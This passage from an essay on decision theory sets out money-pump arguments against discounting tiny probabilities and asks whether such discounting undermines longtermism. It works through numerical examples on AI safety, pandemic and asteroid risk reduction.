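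An example with invented numbers illustrates Kosonen's proof that discounters violate Independence. Suppose a donor ignores probabilities below 1% and can fund one of two projects. Long Shot has a 2% chance of saving 1,000 lives, and One Life saves one person for certain. The donor prefers Long Shot, which saves 20 lives in expectation. Now suppose both projects need a permit, which the government has a 40% chance of granting. Long Shot's chance of success falls to 40% × 2% = 0.8%, so the donor ignores it, while One Life still has a 40% chance of saving someone. The donor now prefers One Life, although the permit requirement reduces both projects' chances of success by the same factor.

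A broker can profit from this reversal if the donor treats each offer as if it were the last, a policy called myopic choice.

1. The donor starts with Long Shot, before the government has decided about the permit. The broker offers to replace it with One Life for $10. The donor sees no value in a 0.8% chance, and pays.
2. If the government grants the permit, Long Shot would again have a 2% chance of success. The broker offers to switch back for another $10, and the donor pays again.

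The donor now has the original project and is $20 poorer. If the government refuses the permit, the donor has no project and is $10 poorer. Either way, the donor would have done better to refuse both offers.

### A money pump for people who look ahead

A donor with foresight would refuse the broker's first offer, knowing they would later switch back. Kosonen's main example therefore works against people who look ahead. This time the donor starts with One Life, and the government has not yet decided whether to grant the permit. The broker offers to take $10, let the donor keep One Life and make no further offers. If the donor refuses and the government grants the permit, the broker will offer a free switch to Long Shot. The donor knows all this from the start and has three plans to choose from.

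| Plan | If the government grants the permit (40%) | Value at the start, with a 1% threshold | Value at the start, with no threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | One life for certain | 0.4 lives | 0.4 lives |
| Pay the fee | One life for certain | 0.4 lives, minus $10 | 0.4 lives, minus $10 |
| Refuse the fee, then switch | 2% chance of 1,000 lives | 0 | 8 lives |

The donor uses backward induction, predicting the last choice first and then working back to the present. Once the permit arrives, the donor would switch, because a 2% chance is large enough to count and a 2% chance of saving 1,000 people is better than saving one. Refusing to pay the fee would lead to the third plan, which the donor currently considers worthless. So the donor pays $10 to keep One Life, which they could have kept for free by refusing both offers. Someone who maximizes expected utility would plan to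 switch, would still want to switch later, and would pay nothing.

The example assumes that the donor's preference for One Life is strong enough to justify paying some small fee, and that only the options still open matter at each choice. Backward induction often requires a more doubtful assumption, that people expect to choose rationally even after they have made an irrational choice. Gustafsson explains how to avoid this assumption in cases like this one. Suppose that refusing the fee were rational. The donor could then reach the second choice without having made a mistake, so they would choose rationally there and switch. But then refusing would be worse than paying, so it can't be rational.

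Gustafsson (2024), in *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable*, shows that foresight also fails to protect people whose preferences run in a cycle. This matters for state discounters, who can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Suppose such a person has A and can pay a small fee to keep it. If they refuse, they can swap A for B, and if they refuse that too, they can swap A for C. They would take C at the last step. Foreseeing this, they would take B at the step before, because they prefer B to C. They therefore pay the fee at the start to avoid ending up with B.

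### The Continuity money pump

The second money pump exploits the sharp cutoff at the threshold. Suppose a donor ignores probabilities below 1%. The donor prefers a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives to saving one life for certain. But the donor considers a 99.9999% chance of getting that 1% gamble worthless, because the overall probability of saving the 1,000 lives is just below 1%. The same is true for any chance short of certainty, which violates Continuity. A donor who holds the slightly reduced gamble will therefore pay a fixed fee to bring it back up to 1%. The exploiter collects the fee and has only a one-in-a-million chance of having to give up anything in return.

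Counting only probabilities strictly above 1% avoids this violation. But it violates a closely related axiom, and the same trick works with a probability just over 1%. Discounters could also reduce the weight of probabilities slightly above the threshold. This would lower the fee, but a larger prize could raise it again.

Kosonen finds this money pump less worrying because the donor at least gets a tiny increase in probability for the fee, whereas in the Independence pump they get nothing. Gustafsson similarly calls the argument for Continuity only "almost" a money-pump argument. The result is still awkward for people who wanted to ignore small probabilities, since they end up paying a lot for tiny changes in probability.

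### Trying to escape

Myopic choice protects the donor from the Independence pump, because a donor who ignores the second offer sees no reason to pay the first fee. But the myopic donor is the one who paid $20 to get Long Shot back. Kosonen describes another problem, using a threshold just below 1%. A myopic discounter accepts a 1% chance of $10 at the risk of losing a cent. If they win, they swap the $10 for a 1% chance of $10,000 and a 99% chance of losing $10. If they win again, they swap the $10,000 for a 1% chance of $10 million and a 99% chance of losing $10,000. The chance of winning each gamble is above the threshold, but at the start the chance of winning all three is one in a million, the kind of chance discounters want to ignore.

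Resolute choice means sticking to a plan even if one would now prefer to abandon it. A resolute donor refuses the fee and then refuses to switch when the permit arrives. Kosonen accepts that this may be tolerable, but shows that resoluteness has terrible results when the unlikely outcome is bad.

Suppose a person ignores probabilities below 1%. They will get a free coffee unless a certain event occurs, which has a probability of 2%. If it occurs, they face a gamble with a 49% chance of a painful death and a 51% chance of the coffee. At the start, the overall chance of death is 0.98%, so they ignore it and prefer this arrangement to one in which they get nothing if the event occurs. But once the event has occurred, the chance of death is 49%, so they no longer ignore it and would rather take nothing. Someone who foresees this would pay a fee to stop themselves from backing out. A resolute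 person, who sticks to their plans, avoids the fee by planning not to back out, but may then have to accept a 49% chance of a painful death for a coffee when they could walk away.

Kosonen says that no reasonable theory recommends this choice. The problem affects all discounters, not only resolute ones, since any discounter would commit to the deadly gamble in advance if they could. How often it could arise depends on the threshold. With Monton's threshold of about 1 in 2 quadrillion, the event that leads to the 49% gamble would have a probability of about one in a quadrillion. Nobody should expect to face it, but the theory's recommendation would still be wrong for anyone who did.

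Gustafsson rejects resolute choice more generally. If people still prefer to switch, sticking to the plan goes against what they care about, all things considered. If they change their preferences to fit the plan, they concede that their original preferences were at fault. And if they value keeping to the plan for its own sake, they care about a past decision whose reasons no longer apply.

Arif Ahmed proposed a policy called self-regulation for people with cyclic preferences. It forbids an option, where possible, if later rational choices could lead from it to a result the person would not have chosen from the full list at the start. Kosonen adapts the policy to plans, but it doesn't help the donor. Of the three plans in the table, the donor would choose to refuse both offers. But paying the fee leads to a worse plan, and refusing it leads to switching, which is also worse by the donor's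 present standards. The policy therefore gives no guidance on whether to pay.

A narrower policy would forbid only paying for a plan that one could keep for free. The donor would then refuse the fee and later switch to Long Shot, losing no money. This policy also lets people back out of the deadly gamble. Kosonen objects with a case in which the donor starts with Long Shot, before the permit decision, and can get One Life in two ways:

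- for $10, with a free offer to switch back if the government grants the permit;
- for $20, with no later offer.

The donor foresees that they would switch back if they took the $10 deal, so they pay $20. The policy allows this because they didn't have One Life to begin with, but they pay twice as much as necessary.

Kosonen also considers a policy that forbids people to pay more than they need to for any plan. The donor then keeps Long Shot and pays nothing. Kosonen finds this policy arbitrary, because it rules out an overpriced plan while allowing one the donor thinks is even worse. The broker can also get around both policies by changing the odds slightly. If the fee buys a 40.001% chance of One Life instead of 40%, the donor is no longer paying for exactly the plan they could have had for free, so neither policy forbids it.

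By Gustafsson's standard, the $20 case is weaker evidence than the original money pump. Gustafsson argues that the sign of irrationality is paying for something one could have kept for free. Missing a better deal isn't enough, because someone who faces an endless series of improving offers has to miss a better deal wherever they stop. The narrower policy therefore withstands Kosonen's first objection, but it fails when the odds change slightly. It also makes the donor refuse a $10 fee while expecting to end up with a gamble they consider worthless. Kosonen concludes that there is no plausible way to avoid the Independence pump and that it greatly undermines probability discounting.

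### Whether being exploitable is irrational

The donor might object that they could never really have kept One Life for free, since they knew they would switch later. Kosonen and Gustafsson reply that the donor's own preferences ruled out that option. They are criticizing those preferences, not the decision to pay, which makes sense for someone who has them.

Gustafsson's defence also relies on the principle that preferences are irrational in every situation if they would force someone to act irrationally in even one possible situation, so it doesn't matter that few people will ever meet such a broker. The philosopher Johanna Thoma objects that money-pump arguments combine two standards of success. Backward induction makes sense if people should pursue what they most want at each moment, while avoiding inferior plans makes sense if they should do well by what they wanted at the start. Gustafsson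 answers that both standards can be correct, since they never conflict for people who maximize expected utility, and that anyone for whom they conflict is irrational. But a discounter could deny that rationality requires people to meet both.

Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), also questions whether people who can be exploited must be irrational. He suggests that rationality in action is a local requirement, not a global one. If so, people could choose rationally at every step and still do badly overall.

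*Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson 2026) shows that such arguments can assume less. The paper is about people who prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds, but half of its proof is more general. Suppose someone prefers X to Y, but knows that they would find Y at least as good as X whatever the answer to some yes-or-no question turned out to be. Elga and Gustafsson show that this person will pay to avoid learning the answer before choosing, even though they could have kept X for free.

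The donor fits this pattern. They prefer One Life before the permit decision, would prefer Long Shot if the government granted the permit, and would be indifferent if it refused, since neither project could then go ahead. The proof assumes rational choice only at points a person could reach without an earlier mistake. But Elga and Gustafsson concede that inferring irrationality from exploitability also requires, among other things, showing that suitable preferences are not exploitable and answering many objections.

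### The money pump against fanaticism

Fanatics are exploitable too, as Kosonen explains in *Tiny probabilities of great value*. The fanatic described earlier has a ticket that gives one more life than the standard St. Petersburg game. Whatever the result, they would trade it for a new standard ticket, even for a fee of $100. Before learning the result, they can pay $50 to keep their ticket and receive no further offers. This is better than losing $100 and ending up with a standard ticket, so the fanatic pays $50 to keep a ticket they could have kept for free.

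The argument comes from Russell and Isaacs (2020). *Infinite Prospects* shows that people with such preferences violate a version of Independence for gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes. It also shows that they pay to avoid information and reject expert advice.

Both money pumps make people pay to stop themselves from later making a choice that they can foresee and don't currently want. But the pump against discounters requires only a few possible outcomes, while the one against fanatics requires a game with no upper limit on its prizes. A fanatic who maximizes expected utility obeys Independence in every finite case, so the donor's broker could not exploit them. Kosonen notes that it is debatable whether we can draw conclusions about finite cases from infinite ones. If we can't, discounters have the more serious problem.

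If they do, neither view has an advantage simply because the other can be exploited. Gustafsson's defence of the four axioms covers only prospects with finitely many outcomes, and extending expected utility theory to infinite ones requires a further principle. People who maximize expected utility with a ceiling on utility avoid both money pumps, because they obey Independence and can't value a game above all of its prizes. Money pumps therefore count in favour of a ceiling, but anyone who combines one with total utilitarianism still has to give up ex ante Pareto.

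## Whether ignoring tiny probabilities defeats the case for the far future

Longtermism is the view that how good our acts are depends mostly on their effects on the far future. The main argument for it is that far more people could live in the future than are alive today, so slightly raising the chance that they will live may do more good than anything a donor can do for people now. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, put the expected number of future beings at 10²⁴ or more. On that estimate, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth as much as saving ten quadrillion lives.

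Most of that number comes from unlikely scenarios. A 0.01% chance that humanity settles the whole Milky Way adds 10³² lives, while a future confined to Earth has only about 10¹⁴. The philosopher Dylan Balfour has shown how close this reasoning comes to Pascal's Mugging. In Balfour's story, a stranger in a pub says that a secret organization is about to release a deadly disease, and that the brewery behind a certain ale is developing the vaccine but needs another £2 for its electricity bill. Because humanity's future is at stake, someone who maximizes expected utility may have to buy the stranger a pint of that ale.

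Ignoring tiny probabilities blocks the stranger's argument, but Kosonen (2023) argues in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* that it does not block longtermism. Kosonen claims only that if people discount tiny probabilities, this gives them no extra reason to reject longtermism. The paper does not endorse discounting or try to prove longtermism. People who discount might think they have an extra reason because the risks are negligible, because the future is too small without the unlikely scenarios, or because no single person makes a difference.

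### Whether the risks are negligible

In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 6. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Ord's total includes a 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe from AI whose goals conflict with ours and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. These estimates are all far above Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, the highest of the three thresholds described earlier.

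Some individual risks are smaller. For extinction from a pandemic this century, Kosonen uses a figure of 1 in 22,000, which is below Buffon's threshold but above Condorcet's. The figure she uses for extinction from a large asteroid is 1 in 15 billion, which is above only Monton's threshold.

Naive discounting can lead someone to ignore even a large risk of extinction if they count extinction in each hour as a separate outcome, as with the patient's certain recovery described earlier. Kosonen considers this absurd, since the total risk could be arbitrarily high.

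Tail discounting can still count extinction when its probability is below the threshold, because it removes only the best and worst outcomes. Extinction is in neither tail if there is a serious chance of a better future and a serious chance of a worse one, such as a world where the suffering of people and animals outweighs everything good. An optimist who rules out worse futures would rank extinction as the worst outcome, but would ignore it completely only if its probability were also below the threshold.

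Someone might object that a rule which keeps such improbable outcomes defeats the purpose of discounting. Kosonen describes a variant that avoids this problem. Under it, we calculate how much better or worse an option is than doing nothing in each state of the world, order these differences from the largest loss to the largest gain, and ignore both ends. The rare state in which a donation prevents extinction is then among the largest gains, so it is ignored. With this variant, the objection becomes one about making a difference, and Kosonen answers it in the same way.

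### Whether the future is big enough

Suppose a donor has $10,000. Malaria bednets save a life for about $4,000, so the money would save 2.5 lives. Kosonen counts longtermism as true in this donor's situation if giving the money to reduce an existential risk would add more than 2.5 expected lives in the far future, which starts 100 years from now. For AI, the calculation has four steps.

1. The chance of an AI-driven catastrophe at least as bad as extinction is 0.1% this century.
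2. Spending $1 billion on AI safety removes 1% of that risk.
3. The donor gives 10⁴/10⁹ of that sum, and so lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.001 × 0.01 × 10⁴/10⁹ = 10⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 10 billion.
4. To gain 2.5 lives, the donor needs an expected 2.5/10⁻¹⁰ = 25 billion future lives.

With a constant population of 11 billion and lives of 80 years, it takes 182 years to reach 25 billion lives. Those years must come after the first century, which humanity might not survive. If humanity's yearly risk of extinction is constant, an expected lifespan of 265 years is enough. The risk could then be as high as 0.38% per year, or about 31% per century, which is well above Ord's estimate of 1 in 6.

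The same method gives much higher requirements for pandemics and asteroids.

| | Assumed effect of spending | Cut in risk from $10,000 | Future lives needed | Expected human lifespan needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $1 billion removes 1% of the risk | 1 in 10 billion | 25 billion | 265 years |
| Pandemic prevention | $250 billion removes 1% | 1 in 50 trillion | 125 trillion | 900,000 years |
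| Asteroid detection | $1.2 billion removes 5% | 1 in 33 quadrillion | 83 quadrillion | 600 million years |

The average hominin species lasts about a million years, which would be just long enough for pandemic prevention to pass. Asteroid detection needs more than half of the billion years that Earth will stay habitable. But AI safety passes without space settlement or digital minds, and it doesn't rely on a small chance of an extremely long future. At the break-even level of risk, the first 2,000 years account for 264 of the expected 265 years, and the chance of surviving that long is about 1 in 2,000, which is above all three thresholds.

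The result is less secure if the far future starts later. Tarsney (2020), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, sometimes uses 1,000 years as the boundary. On Kosonen's method, the required lifespan then rises to about 725 years, but a constant extinction risk of 1 in 6 per century gives humanity only about 550. Tarsney also models how the effects of our acts fade as they become harder to predict, and finds that on some plausible assumptions the case for longtermism depends heavily on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs.

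### How the AI estimates affect the result

Kosonen takes the AI figures from Greaves and MacAskill, who call 0.1% a highly conservative estimate and report that experts tend to put the risk at 1–10%. In a 2018 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome at any time was 5%. These estimates predate today's AI systems, so the table shows results for different levels of risk, still assuming that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk.

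| AI risk this century | Cut from $10,000 | Future lives needed | Cut from $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion | 25 billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 1 billion | 2.5 billion | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 200 million | 500 million | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10% (Ord) | 1 in 100 million | 250 million | 1 in 1,000 |

At 10%, the donor may not need to count benefits in the far future. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive today, cutting its probability by 1 in 100 million saves 80 of them in expectation, far more than bednets do. Kosonen notes that reducing existential risk could be right for such reasons even if longtermism were false.

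The other input is less certain, since Greaves and MacAskill concede that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" about the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. If $1 billion removed only 0.01% of a 0.1% risk, the donor would need 2.5 trillion future lives, which would take about 18,000 years. Their case also relied on low spending at the time, when the only major foundation focusing on the field gave it less than $30 million a year. Each further dollar may achieve less as budgets grow.

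### High risk and a short future

A higher risk gives the donor more to prevent, but it also shortens the future they are trying to save. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad explores this with a model of Ord's in which every century has the same value *v* and the same extinction risk *r*. People who survive the present century can then expect (1 − *r*)/*r* more centuries, or four if *r* is 20%. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth *f* × *v*, whatever the initial risk. Halving it from 20% to 10% is therefore worth the same as halving it from 2% to 1%, and removing it completely is worth only one extra century. Thorstad concludes that people who think existential risk is high have less reason to consider its reduction astronomically valuable.

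Reducing extinction risk can save more lives than bednets even if the future does not have astronomical value. On Kosonen's population figures, a century contains 13.75 billion lives. If the risk of extinction is 20% per century, the expected future is four more centuries, or 55 billion lives. If the donor cuts the risk by 1 in 10 billion, that saves 5.5 lives in expectation, about twice as many as bednets would. If the risk is 50%, the expected future is only one more century, so the same cut saves 1.4 lives and bednets are better. Pandemic prevention and asteroid detection save fewer lives than bednets at either level of risk.

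Many people who expect both high risk and a long future believe in a "time of perils", in which risk is high now but will soon become very low. Thorstad starts with a risk of 20% per century and considers cutting this century's risk by a tenth. The cut is worth 16 centuries of human life if the danger lasts two centuries and risk then drops to 0.1% per century, but only a tenth of a century if the danger lasts fifty centuries. Even if the danger lasts just two centuries, pandemic prevention would beat bednets only if the later risk fell below about 1 in 11,000 per century.

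Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far, because the dangers come from powerful technologies and later technologies will probably be even more powerful. Thorstad also considers hopes that humanity will become wiser too vague to support such a large drop. But Thorstad leaves aside the suggestion that advanced AI could end the danger, for instance by putting one body in charge of managing risks. Kosonen treats the development of such AI as a possible turning point, after which the yearly risk might be much lower.

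### One donor makes no difference

In *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, an interview, Kosonen calls the objection about making a difference the strongest of the three. Even if the risk from AI is large, one donor almost certainly won't affect it. On the 0.1% estimate, there is about a 1 in 1,000 chance that AI causes a catastrophe whatever the donor does, and about a 999 in 1,000 chance that it doesn't. The remaining 1 in 10 billion is the chance that the donation changes the outcome. Someone who ignores improbable states would ignore that chance, conclude that the donation achieves nothing, and favor giving to bednets instead.

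State discounting has the faults described earlier, such as ranking a dominated option above the one that dominates it. Kosonen adds that its proponents have no good reason to treat every way of preventing a catastrophe as a single state. If they instead separate states by how good their outcomes are, they may ignore a donor who is very likely to make a difference, just because the donor could do so in many slightly different ways.

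A more general reply concerns what Parfit called Each-We Dilemmas, in which each person does better by a theory's standards but everyone together does worse. In Kosonen's example, an asteroid will almost certainly hit Earth unless one of many defence systems stops it. Suppose there are 100,000 systems, each with an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of success, and firing one has a small cost. If they all fire, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. But an operator with Buffon's threshold ignores a 1 in 20,000 chance and considers only the cost. If every operator reasons this way, nobody fires and the asteroid almost certainly hits.

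Discounters can't justify firing by its expected benefits, as expected value theory justifies voting. They need a principle that Kosonen calls Collective Difference-Making, under which people should take others' choices into account and consider whether the group has a non-negligible chance of making a difference. The principle does not bring back Pascal's Mugging. However many people the same mugger approaches, their combined chance of a reward is still tiny, because he either has magical powers or doesn't.

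Kosonen then presents a dilemma. If groups count, the AI donor belongs to a group whose $1 billion lowers the risk by 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000, which Kosonen considers non-negligible. If groups don't count, discounting implies that everyone should let the asteroid hit, which makes it implausible. Kosonen concludes that in either case discounting does not undermine longtermism.

How well this works depends on the threshold. The next table compares one donor's effect with that of the whole programme, using the 0.1% estimate for AI.

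| | One donor's $10,000 | Thresholds reached | Whole programme | Thresholds reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | Monton's | 1 in 100,000 | Condorcet's and Monton's |
| Pandemic prevention | 1 in 50 trillion | Monton's | 1 in 2.2 million | Monton's |
| Asteroid detection | 1 in 33 quadrillion | None | 1 in 300 billion | Monton's |

With Monton's threshold, the AI donor's chance is large enough to count on its own. With Buffon's, even the group's chance is negligible, unless the AI risk is at least 1% or the group can spend $10 billion equally well. Discounters who use either of the older thresholds would also ignore the whole pandemic and asteroid programmes. Kosonen allows for this, saying that discounting may still affect which risks longtermists should work on, because people may be unable to reduce some of them noticeably, even together.

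### The cost of counting groups

Kosonen discusses several ways to justify Collective Difference-Making. Perhaps groups have reasons to act, which give their members reasons to do their part. Rule-consequentialists, who follow the rules whose acceptance would have the best results, would presumably tell the operators to fire. The philosopher Julia Nefsky argues that people can help bring about a result without making a difference to it, as long as the result is still open and depends on whether enough people act. But Kosonen is unsure whether Nefsky would apply this to the asteroid case.

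These justifications do not suit utilitarians who consider only what one person's act would cause. Evidential decision theory might suit utilitarians better. It evaluates an act by what one should expect to happen given that one chooses it, including what the choice indicates about other people. An operator who fires gains evidence that similar operators will fire too. This works only if the operators are similar enough for one's choice to be strong evidence about the others' choices.

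Counting groups also conflicts with separability, because whether an operator should fire depends on how many other operators face the same choice, however far away they are. Kosonen also asks whether small children, animals, AI and intelligent aliens count. If some of them are left out, the dilemma can return. Suppose an asteroid is heading for each of many planets, and each planet has one defence system that will probably miss. If every planet ignores the others, none fires, although at least one planet would probably have survived if they had all fired. But if everyone everywhere counts, there may be so many similar choices that discounters can hardly ever ignore a small probability.

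Nobody knows how many such choices there are, and discounting tiny probabilities can't settle the matter. Suppose someone gives a tiny probability to the existence of countless other agents who face similar choices. If they ignore that possibility, the group of agents is small, which seems to justify ignoring it, but if they take it seriously, the group is huge, which seems to justify taking it seriously.

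Kosonen leaves these problems unsolved, because the dilemma is supposed to work whether or not they have solutions. But the second half of the dilemma is weaker than the first. Discounting can lead people to let the asteroid hit, which is a reason to give it up. People who keep discounting anyway, perhaps because they find fanaticism even less plausible, can still say that the lone donor's chance of making a difference is negligible and buy bednets.

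Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, argues that it is difficult to find a view that undermines mainstream longtermist projects without also undermining voting, wearing a seatbelt or building safer nuclear reactors. Heikkinen (2022), in *Evaluating strong longtermism*, recommends tail discounting as the best way for longtermists to avoid fanaticism, and also proposes treating strong longtermism as a guide for states instead of individuals. This would make the objection about lone donors less pressing, since a government can fund a whole programme by itself.

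Greaves and MacAskill, whose case for strong longtermism is now a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad 2025), consider fanaticism one of the most pressing objections to it. According to the *Summary* of their paper, they worry that it might seem fanatical to spend $1 billion for a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. The same money would save about 250,000 lives if spent on bednets. Kosonen counts this group effort's chance of success as non-negligible. One of Greaves and MacAskill's replies is that rejecting fanaticism also has implausible consequences, as Beckstead and Thomas show. This may persuade people who are undecided about tiny probabilities. People who already discount them need a reply like Kosonen's, which will persuade them only if their threshold for discounting is below the group's chance of success.
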